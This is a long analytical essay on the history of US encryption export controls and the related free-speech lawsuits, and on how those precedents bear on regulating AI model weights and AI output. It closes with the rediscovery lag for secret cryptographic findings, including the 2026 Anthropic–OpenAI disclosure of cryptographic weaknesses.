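The committee published its report in May 1996. According to *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the report recommended that the government promote commercial encryption, allow exports of DES and gradually relax the controls without abolishing them. The committee judged that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm, but it accepted the intelligence agencies' case against ending the controls at once.

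In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to move mass-market encryption software from the munitions list to the Commerce list, a popular compromise. The committee sympathised, but pointed out that the move would not free a product for export if national security officials still influenced the licensing decision.

President Clinton moved all non-military encryption to the Commerce list in November 1996. The White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's importance to the American economy. The detailed rules in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) confirmed the committee's warning. Companies could export 56-bit products for the next two years only if they promised to develop or market products with key recovery, which would let officials decrypt messages without the user's knowledge.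 The Commerce Department would check their progress every six months. Most stronger products without key recovery still needed a licence.

Clinton also cancelled one of the main advantages of the Commerce list. He decided that exporting encryption could harm national security even if foreign companies already sold equivalent products, and that the government couldn't discuss the evidence publicly without revealing secrets. Admiral Inman had made a similar claim about his own evidence in 1979. The new rules controlled source code on a disk but exempted the same code in print, although officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could read.

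Software companies objected that the controls were costing them a lot of money, but industry estimates varied widely. One trade association cited a survey that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million. Another said that year that $6–9 billion of revenue was at risk. A third predicted that by 2000 companies might forgo $3–6 billion a year in sales of encryption products and a further $30–60 billion in sales of related computer systems. All of these figures came from groups whose members sold the products, and revenue described as "at risk" might not have been lost. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

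Lost sales are hard even to define. If a foreign company rejects an American word processor because its encryption is weak, the seller loses the price of the whole program, although few people buy a word processor for its encryption. The customer may also have had other reasons, such as price, and need not tell the seller about them. Still, the committee thought the losses were significant even at the lowest estimates, a few hundred million dollars a year, and were likely to grow.

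The example of Brokat, a German company, is more persuasive than the totals. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a government advisory group that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption brought in 10% or less of Brokat's revenue, so American firms had lost much more than encryption sales.

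Hoffman and colleagues also tried to count the foreign products that customers could buy instead of American ones. To update a survey begun in 1993, they posted requests to mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. By May 1999 they had found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries, up from 656 products from 29 countries at the end of 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers with longer keys than DES.

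Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of this work, and two of the five authors worked for a security software company. The team looked mainly for new products and updated only some of the old entries, so a few of the 805 products may no longer have been on sale. The team judged that foreign products were on average as good as American ones.

The National Research Council's committee had been less impressed by an earlier version of the survey. The survey's compilers had obtained fewer than 10% of the products and knew the rest from brochures and manuals. Some of these documents described products with elementary mistakes, including a British one that accepted single-character keys. The committee had no reason to think comparable American products were any better. The Commerce Department and the NSA, which had the opposite interest to the compilers, reported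 in 1996 that they had found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Both sides could be right, because hundreds of specialist products might exist without any competing directly with Windows.

The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit products in 1998 and backed away from key recovery. It announced a much larger change in September 1999, while the rules were being challenged in court.

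The new rules, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption with keys of any length to any foreign customer except a government, once officials had reviewed the product or held a complete application for 30 days without objecting. They could sell widely available "retail" products to governments too. Programmers who published their source code freely only had to email the department a copy or a web address, so Zimmermann could have posted PGP legally by sending one email.

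Sales of other strong products to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait and the separate rules for government customers on exports to the European Union and eight other countries. So the government largely gave up trying to delay strong encryption, but it could still inspect many products before companies exported them.

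The Commerce Department still controls exports of non-military encryption. It reviews some products before export and restricts sales to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Encryption designed for military use remains on the munitions list.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) argue in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* that the controls failed. They write that a 1999 survey showed that export restrictions on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world", while putting American companies at a disadvantage.

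Schneier and colleagues tried to repeat the earlier survey and found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They found that 44% of the foreign products were free and that very few products from the 1999 list were still around. They argued from these results that criminals could easily avoid any American law requiring a back door. Schneier told Fortune (2016) that the list was not comprehensive, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 may not mean that fewer existed.

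Neither survey is enough to show that the controls "did nothing". A list of products shows what a determined buyer could find, but not how many people used the products or how many there would have been if American companies had been free to export.

Supporters of the controls pointed out in 1996 that few businesses abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the government intercepted was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption. The controls clearly limited American sales, and foreign companies had not yet filled the gap. Industry's complaints about lost sales strengthen this argument, since controls that companies could ignore would have cost them little.

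But few Americans used encryption either, though no law stopped them. The committee concluded that the export controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible, but did not say how much each contributed. Inman's remark that there was "a supply but no demand" fits the lack of interest. Low American use doesn't show that the export controls had no effect, though, because they had also weakened the encryption in products such as Windows NT and Netscape's browser.

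A better test is what foreign customers did when they couldn't buy strong American encryption. The NSA could go on reading the messages of those who went without, but when customers bought a German product instead, American companies lost a sale and the NSA gained nothing. In 1996 most customers seem to have gone without, but Brokat's success and the growing number of foreign products suggest that more were finding alternatives by 1999. So the controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, while losing American companies more sales each year. The 40-bit limit dates from 1992 and online commerce only took off a few years later, so for most users the delay probably lasted years rather than decades.

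The delay most affected those who used whatever encryption came with their computers, such as small companies and the governments of poorer countries. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the committee thought that the hostile states the NSA most wanted to monitor were also the least likely to have qualms about pirating American software.

The export controls were still useful to the NSA, which could tolerate a leak like PGP. When someone started using PGP, the NSA lost access only to that person's messages and could still read those of everyone who hadn't installed it. Dangerous-capability information is different if a single person can use it to cause a disaster, because a restriction that delays most people for five years may not delay the most determined person at all. An attempt to slow a whole country's use of AI is more like the encryption controls, because a few leaked copies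 need not defeat it. Anyone judging the American government's 2026 export directive on two Anthropic models therefore needs to know whether it was meant to keep dangerous information from every individual or to slow a country's use of AI.

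## Whether code and model weights are protected speech

Three men sued the government over its export rules for encryption software. Phil Karn was the engineer with the floppy disk, Daniel Bernstein was a mathematician, and Peter Junger taught law. All three argued that source code is speech, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", protected their right to publish it. None of the cases ended in a final ruling that the export rules were unconstitutional, so they are weaker precedents than people suggest when they cite them to argue that the government can't stop anyone from releasing an AI model.

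### Asking permission to publish

A prior restraint is a court order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing something, whereas most speech laws punish people after they publish. American judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. An official who can refuse permission may abuse that power without anyone noticing, and writers may censor themselves to stay on good terms with the official.

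The government can overcome this presumption in an emergency. In 1971 it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, but the Supreme Court ruled against it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to prove publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

A licensing system can also survive a First Amendment challenge if it has proper safeguards. The Supreme Court listed three in a 1965 film censorship case: officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove the case for suppression. Admiral Inman's 1979 proposal included similar safeguards, but the export rules did not allow courts to review a refusal.

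The government has more freedom to regulate something because of what it does than because of the message it conveys. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld a law against destroying draft cards, even when people burned them in protest, because the law's purpose was unrelated to suppressing speech. Such a law must pass intermediate scrutiny, which means that it must serve an important interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. A law that targets a particular message or topic must be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass.

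A programmer can read encryption source code to learn how a cipher works, and a computer can run it once a compiler has translated it into object code, the 0s and 1s that the machine executes. The State Department told Karn that it controlled his disk "because it is a product that can perform cryptographic functions", not because of anything the disk expressed.

Research papers were an easier case. In 1978 the Justice Department concluded internally that the arms rules could not block them. That conclusion bound nobody, but Pierce agreed with it in 1984, partly because the rules did not require court review. Also in 1978, a federal appeals court read the rules on technical data narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and the State Department later adopted that reading. By the 1990s the argument was mostly about software.

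### Karn's disk

Karn spent a year appealing inside the State Department, whose officials had cleared a textbook for export but not a disk containing the same code. He sued in September 1995 and lost six months later. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the arms export law stopped courts from reviewing whether the disk belonged on the munitions list, but that he could still consider the constitutional claim. He assumed, without deciding, that the code was speech. Because officials wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, not to suppress an idea, he applied the draft-card test and found that the restriction passed.

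Karn had argued that the restriction achieved nothing, because foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to examine it. He also thought it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The test became very easy to pass, because Richey could hardly tell whether the rule restricted more speech than necessary without asking whether it worked.

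After Richey's ruling, President Clinton moved encryption to the Commerce Department's list, and in January 1997 the appeals court sent *Karn v. Department of State* back so that the lower court could consider the new rules. The Commerce Department also turned Karn down, and he amended his complaint. The January 2000 rules then freed published source code. Karn (2000) explained in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that he had let the court dismiss his case because there was nothing left to fight over and "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

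### Bernstein's cipher

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the arms rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code that nobody can work backwards from. He thought the distinction was absurd, and to make the point he wrote Snuffle, less than four printed pages of source code that showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the source code, for instructions in English, and for an academic paper on the method. Officials dropped the licence requirement for the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

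The trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld that ruling by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it can control a computer. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and said this shouldn't give officials the power to license speech.

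Fletcher based the decision on how the licensing worked. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. They could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. Fletcher held that such a system was unconstitutional whatever its purpose, so she did not have to decide whether the rules targeted the expression in code or its function.

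Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. It did not cover all software, she expressed no opinion on object code, and the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause an immediate disaster. Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought that most people who exported it wanted to use it, not discuss it. He would have let Bernstein challenge how officials had treated his own work, but not the rules as a whole. The third judge, Myron Bright, sided with Fletcher but saw some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to hear the case.

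The 1999 ruling no longer has legal force, because the same court withdrew it on 30 September that year and ordered a larger panel of judges to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then loosened the rules, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them and said researchers working together at a conference need not email officials every time they changed an algorithm. According to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), the trial judge relied on these promises when she dismissed the case a year later, without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein he could come back if officials made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

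### Junger's website

Junger wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that the export rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but he would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. A trial judge then ruled that encryption source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect.

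In April 2000 appeal judges in the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*. They held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read either. But they also held that judges should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

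The court did not decide whether the government had shown this. The rules had changed three months earlier, so the judges sent the case back. The trial judge would first have had to decide whether Junger could challenge the new rules as a whole, but Junger settled. In comments reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, he said he hadn't wanted to risk losing what he had won on appeal, although he still considered the new rules constitutionally questionable. *Junger* is now the leading ruling that source code is protected speech, but it binds federal courts in only four states and did not strike down any rule.

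All three men got most of what they wanted, but the government never had to defend its rules to a final judgment because it changed them, or promised not to enforce them, whenever a court came close to deciding. An AI company that sued over a licence might also get most of what it wanted without establishing a right that anyone else could use. Karn waited almost six years, and most AI models would be obsolete after that long.

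### The dispute over weights

In October 2026 it was still unclear whether model weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) acknowledged in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that they usually aren't. He first reads the encryption cases narrowly. In his view, judges protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, so those rulings don't protect code that nobody uses in that way.

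He also argues that a thing doesn't become speech just because people can learn from it, since by that standard everything would be speech. He quotes another law professor, Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand it over and let someone take it apart. Robbing a bank can likewise teach people how to rob one.

Rozenshtein puts weights in the same category as the padlock. A typical model has billions of weights, and even a skilled engineer can't tell what they mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer. People distribute them mainly so that machines can run them. He concludes that there is no general right to distribute weights, although he generally supports open models as a matter of policy.

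A researcher could reply that publishing weights does communicate something, because other scientists can then check claims about the model and study how it works. Fletcher made a similar point about source code, which cryptographers compile to test one another's ciphers. Rozenshtein considers a similar objection, that weights are scientific data like the raw output of a DNA sequencer, and answers that their primary use is still to run the model. That is probably true of most downloads. But Nelson said much the same about encryption code, and Fletcher replied that the government had offered no evidence for it, so a court might want evidence about how researchers use weights.

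Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree with Rozenshtein and compare weights to object code. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but Fletcher left that question open because Snuffle involved none, and the trial judge had thought that object code was protected. The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle whether weights are protected.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026, after the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. It argued that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption, starting from the claim that software users need good tools to communicate freely. It added that officials can easily abuse export controls, especially without clear and fair standards. EFF accepted that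 real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if they are rational and evenhanded.

Taken alone, the argument about tools would also cover phones and electricity, since people need them to communicate. But Rozenshtein accepts part of it, agreeing that the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code is not itself speech. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, similarly sees the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling on violent video games as protecting new communications technologies. Rozenshtein replies that most people use AI through a company's servers, so limiting the distribution of weights would not stop them.

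That is a good defence of a rule about weights, but export controls could go further. In June 2026 Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that they could cover the weights alone, dangerous content that a model can produce, or any access to the running model. The directive to Anthropic appeared to cover access, and the company shut both models down to comply. Rozenshtein's reply doesn't help a government that restricts access, because people cut off from the servers can't use the model at all.

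EFF's complaint about standards is more persuasive, because unlimited discretion was also the main defect Fletcher found in the encryption rules. But prior restraint law helps only people whose activity is closely connected with expression, so EFF would still have to win the argument about speech. It could avoid this difficulty by arguing retaliation, because the government may not punish a company for its public statements. EFF believes that earlier sanctions on Anthropic were retaliation for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court had temporarily blocked those sanctions. EFF left open whether the export directive had the same motive.

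Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The protections Mark and Scher list for a licensing system are clear standards, prompt decisions, court review and a burden on the government to justify refusals. This seems sensible, but officials would have to explain in court why a model is dangerous, which could expose the secrets at issue, as Inman had feared with cryptography.

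### From research papers to AI answers

Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research and stopping people from publishing it would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge accepted such an argument in 1979, when he stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published related material, the government dropped the case, and no higher court reviewed the decision.

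A paper containing a working recipe for a pandemic virus might meet the same standard. A paper on cheaper ways to train language models almost certainly wouldn't, because any disaster would depend on what many other people did later. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions, concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even risks of human extinction. So American courts would probably reject compulsory prepublication review of ordinary AI research, which Scher later proposed as one way to enforce a research ban.

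Training code is mostly text that engineers write, read and discuss, so the reasoning in *Junger* applies directly. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it, though perhaps less strongly when a company wrote it for a commercial product. But protection would not guarantee a right to publish it. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it. Mark and Scher cite later cases in which judges upheld restrictions on nuclear simulation software and on code for making untraceable guns. They argue that the government's interest in controlling what the software does persuaded the judges more than doubts about whether software is speech.

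Whether code is protected may also depend on how complete it is. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function, which helped Fletcher see it as an explanation rather than a product. A complete program that could train a dangerous model as soon as someone ran it would be easier to restrict.

A weights file is the least certain case. A judge who accepted Rozenshtein's argument would treat the file much like a machine, while one who followed Fletcher might protect weights that scientists had released for study. Rozenshtein allows that the First Amendment would apply if someone released weights as a protest against AI regulation, but he expects that the government could still win under the draft-card test.

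People who publish weights openly may not need a constitutional right to do so, because the export rules already exempt widely available software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes this exemption as writing First Amendment values into the rules. But the exemption is only a regulation, and in the 1990s officials denied it to encryption software.

When an AI system answers a question about a pathogen, it isn't obvious whose speech the answer is. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will soon give a model rights of its own. They expect courts to protect people who use a model to express themselves, and they think readers' rights are perhaps the best argument for protecting what it writes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that the government shouldn't decide which answers an AI system may give. If AI output is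 speech, even instructions for making a biological weapon are speech, and a law against supplying them must pass strict scrutiny.

Courts could well uphold such a law. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful conflict resolution to foreign terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer that the government could defend a rule meant to prevent future biological attacks. The rule would still have to be narrow. A ban on laboratory instructions for producing a weapon would be much more likely to survive than a ban on answering questions about dangerous viruses, because doctors and students have good reasons to ask them.

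A company can make its own model refuse such questions, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. The law is less clear when officials help decide what the model refuses. Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the export dispute, on 1 July 2026, with new filters whose thresholds the Commerce Department had reviewed. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* (2026), a commentary by speechmap, objects that the two sides negotiated in private, with no published standard and no way to have the result reviewed. Fletcher found similar defects in the encryption rules. A court would probably also consider how freely Anthropic had agreed to the filters.

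Instead of reviewing answers in advance, a government could make companies pay for harmful ones. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit is considering a Minnesota law that makes companies liable for AI tools that create fake nude images, whether or not the companies meant any harm. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects that the case may settle what a company must have known or intended to be liable. Companies don't need permission to publish under a law like this, so the government can avoid the presumption against prior restraints. But a company that could be liable for any dangerous answer about a pathogen might make its model refuse harmless questions too.

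## How long a withheld discovery stays secret

American law makes it hard for a government to stop people from publishing, but a company whose AI model finds a dangerous flaw can choose to keep it secret without going to court. Whether that protects anyone depends on the rediscovery lag, the time between a secret discovery and its independent discovery by someone else. Historians know enough about two secrets from the 1970s to measure this lag. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that they were keeping a cryptographic discovery secret.

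### The British discovery of public-key cryptography

In the late 1960s James Ellis worked for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British counterpart of the NSA. While looking for a cheaper way to supply the armed forces with keys, he came across a wartime report from an American telephone laboratory about protecting phone calls. In the scheme it described, the receiver adds random noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, but the receiver knows exactly what they added and can subtract it, so the caller needs no secret.

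Ellis realised that encrypted messages might work the same way. In January 1970 he wrote an internal paper proving this was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method, and for almost four years neither could his colleagues. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined GCHQ in September 1973, heard about the problem and solved it in about half an hour. The cipher he described in a November 1973 memo was essentially RSA.

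Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson doubted that it could work and looked for the mistake. He didn't find one, but in 1974 he came up with a second method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over a line that someone else is tapping. He didn't write it up until August 1976.

By then outsiders had discovered it too. Diffie thought of paired public and private keys in 1975. In the spring of 1976 he and Hellman found the same method as Williamson, and they published in November. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found their version of Cocks's cipher in April 1977.

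GCHQ gained little from its head start. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and as far as is publicly known, the agency deployed neither method before the academics published. Secrecy kept the idea from foreign governments for a few years, but Inman recalled that they were slow to use it even after publication.

Secrecy also did little harm at first, since few businesses in 1973 had computers that could have used Cocks's cipher. But a small group working in secret will miss things. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper also proposed digital signatures, which let anyone use a public key to check who wrote a message, and the GCHQ mathematicians seem not to have thought of them. Signatures now protect software updates and bank payments. The three men also received no public credit until GCHQ disclosed their work in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

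### An attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

The second secret is closer to what the AI companies found, because it was a way to break ciphers, whereas Ellis, Cocks and Williamson had hidden a way to protect messages.

In 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published differential cryptanalysis, a technique for finding a cipher's key by comparing how pairs of messages are encrypted. If a cipher simply added a secret key to each message, encrypting 5 and 8 would give results that differ by 3, whatever the key was. Real ciphers also pass the data through substitution tables, which scramble the differences, but usually not quite evenly. If a particular input difference produces a particular output difference more often than chance would predict, an attacker who encrypts enough chosen pairs can work out which keys would explain the pattern.

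DES scrambles data in sixteen rounds. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher resisted their methods surprisingly well. Their best attack on it needed about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained in 1994 that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had designed the substitution tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret, because the attack worked on many other ciphers and the United States would have lost its lead if IBM had published it. Steven Levy reported in his history *Crypto* (2001) that the NSA had apparently already known of the attack.

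This worked well for people who used DES. From 1977 they had a cipher that resisted the attack, thirteen years before the attack became public. Secrecy may also have helped the NSA read foreign messages, though nobody outside the agency knows which ones.

The secrecy hurt designers of other ciphers. Japan's telephone company published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's technique easily broke it and several others. Anyone who relied on such a cipher before 1990 was exposed to every agency that knew the attack, and the Americans who could have warned them did not.

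### Measuring the lag

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found independently | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 (Ellis) | 1975 (Diffie) | About 5 years |
| A cipher based on splitting products of primes | November 1973 (Cocks) | April 1977 (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman) | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing on a key over a tapped line | 1974 (Williamson) | Spring 1976 (Diffie and Hellman) | About 2 years |
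| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 (IBM) | By 1990 (Biham and Shamir) | About 16 years |

The first three lags are short considering how few people outside government worked on cryptography. They might have been shorter if more people had known there was something to find. Rivest and his colleagues started looking only after reading Diffie and Hellman's paper, so they worked on the problem for only about five of the 41 months between Cocks's discovery and their own. A secret is therefore less safe once outsiders learn that it exists, even if they learn nothing else.

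Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. One possible reason is that DES was the cipher academics most wanted to break, and its designers had already made it resistant to the technique, so anyone who tried it on DES would have had discouraging results.

Four lags from two episodes are too few to give a reliable average, and they could be biased in either direction. The average may be too short because the table omits any secrets that outsiders still don't know about. It may be too long because every lag is measured to publication, which misses earlier rediscoveries that were kept secret. If Soviet codebreakers discovered differential cryptanalysis in 1980, they had good reason to keep it secret, and the real lag was six years instead of sixteen.

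### When keeping quiet protects people

Keeping a flaw secret protects the public only if users have the fix in place before a hostile party rediscovers the flaw. If users need three years to replace a weak cipher, secrecy works when an enemy takes five years to find the weakness, but an enemy who finds it after two leaves them unknowingly exposed for a year.

Publishing a flaw in a cipher exposes users immediately, but it may also make them replace the cipher sooner. Suppose publication would cut the replacement time from three years to one, and attackers could use the flaw as soon as they read about it. Users would then be exposed for one year. If the discoverer kept quiet, users would be exposed for three years minus the rediscovery lag. So secrecy is better in this example only if the lag is longer than two years.

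Encrypted messages make the condition harder to meet, because a spy can record them now and decrypt them later. The mathematician Michele Mosca pointed out that some secrets will get out if the time people need to switch ciphers plus the time the messages must stay secret is longer than the time until an attacker can break the old cipher. For example, if an attack is ten years away, a diplomatic cable sent today that must stay secret for twenty years could be read ten years too early, even if everyone switches ciphers tomorrow.

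The lag also depends on how many teams are searching. Suppose, for illustration, that each hostile team has a one in ten chance of finding the flaw in any year, and that the teams work independently. One team has a 90% chance of failing in the first year. The chance that five teams all fail that year is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds.

| Hostile teams searching | Chance that one finds it within a year | Chance within two years | Average wait |
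|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% | 10 years |
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 41% | 65% | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 1.1 years |

If the fix took two years, secrecy would probably protect users if one or two teams were looking for the flaw, but would almost certainly fail if twenty were. Better tools would also make secrecy less likely to last. If AI doubled each team's yearly chance of finding the flaw from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five teams would find it within a year would rise from 41% to 67%.

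Real teams aren't independent, because they read the same papers. They may all miss the same idea, in which case extra teams add less than the table suggests. But AI makes it much easier to add searchers. Someone with a capable model and enough chips can run many copies at once, whereas in 1974 the only way to add a cryptographer was to train a person.

### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. Correcting a programming mistake therefore won't remove them, and the companies recommended moving to different ciphers.

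They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the ciphers, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies also did not reveal how serious the weaknesses were. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, pointed out that the findings might break the affected ciphers completely or only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions behind them. Cryptographers would consider either result serious, but only the first would let someone read other people's messages.

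It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, one has already rediscovered the other's secret, probably within months. If they found different ones, secrecy still looks less likely to last, because two teams with similar models made such discoveries at about the same time and a third might do so as well.

The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to American officials and consulted them closely on "what to disclose and when". The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate threat.

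His word "new" is hard to check. GCHQ did not announce in 1977 that Rivest and his colleagues had repeated Cocks's work, and an agency that had already found these weaknesses would have good reason not to mention it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, similarly observed in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew.

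### Two notices on the same day

The public had first heard about the discoveries on 2 December, from two notices that seemed to conflict. The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said jointly that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. In a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

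The notices may not conflict, since a threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread. They also had different readers. The NSA was addressing the people who run and supply the government's classified and military networks, where some information must stay secret for decades. By Mosca's sum, those people have to act long before an attack is practical. The joint notice was partly meant to reassure everyone else.

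The NSA told its readers to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built, could quickly factor the product of two primes and so break RSA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore approved ciphers that rely on other kinds of mathematics. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these ciphers also do not share the newly discovered weaknesses, so switching to them would protect against those as well.

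The move to quantum-resistant encryption was already under way, and President Trump had signed an order in June to accelerate it. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that national security systems faced a deadline on 1 January. The NSA also published guidance telling operators of these systems to find and remove several older encryption methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that some of these methods are widely used to secure websites.

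Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster timetable the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, said he was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA and called it "quite rare". Anthropic and OpenAI later said they would switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, which they had expected to take several years.

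### A week of guessing

Two days before the notices, Anthropic had published papers on weaknesses in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum ciphers, so many people confused this research with the secret findings. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, explained the difference. According to Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the published attack would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today.

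NIST added little on 3 December, when it said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the older standards. Soghoian complained that NIST named no algorithms and seemed to be responding only to the published lattice research.

Experts offered hints and deductions about the secret, several of which Soghoian collected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. (Elliptic-curve cryptography is another public-key method, which protects much of the web with shorter keys than RSA.) Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a popular cryptography library, inferred from the methods flagged in the NSA guidance that the secret might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer.

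Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", though he noted that cryptographers use this word differently from most people. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought everyone was reading too much into the notices.

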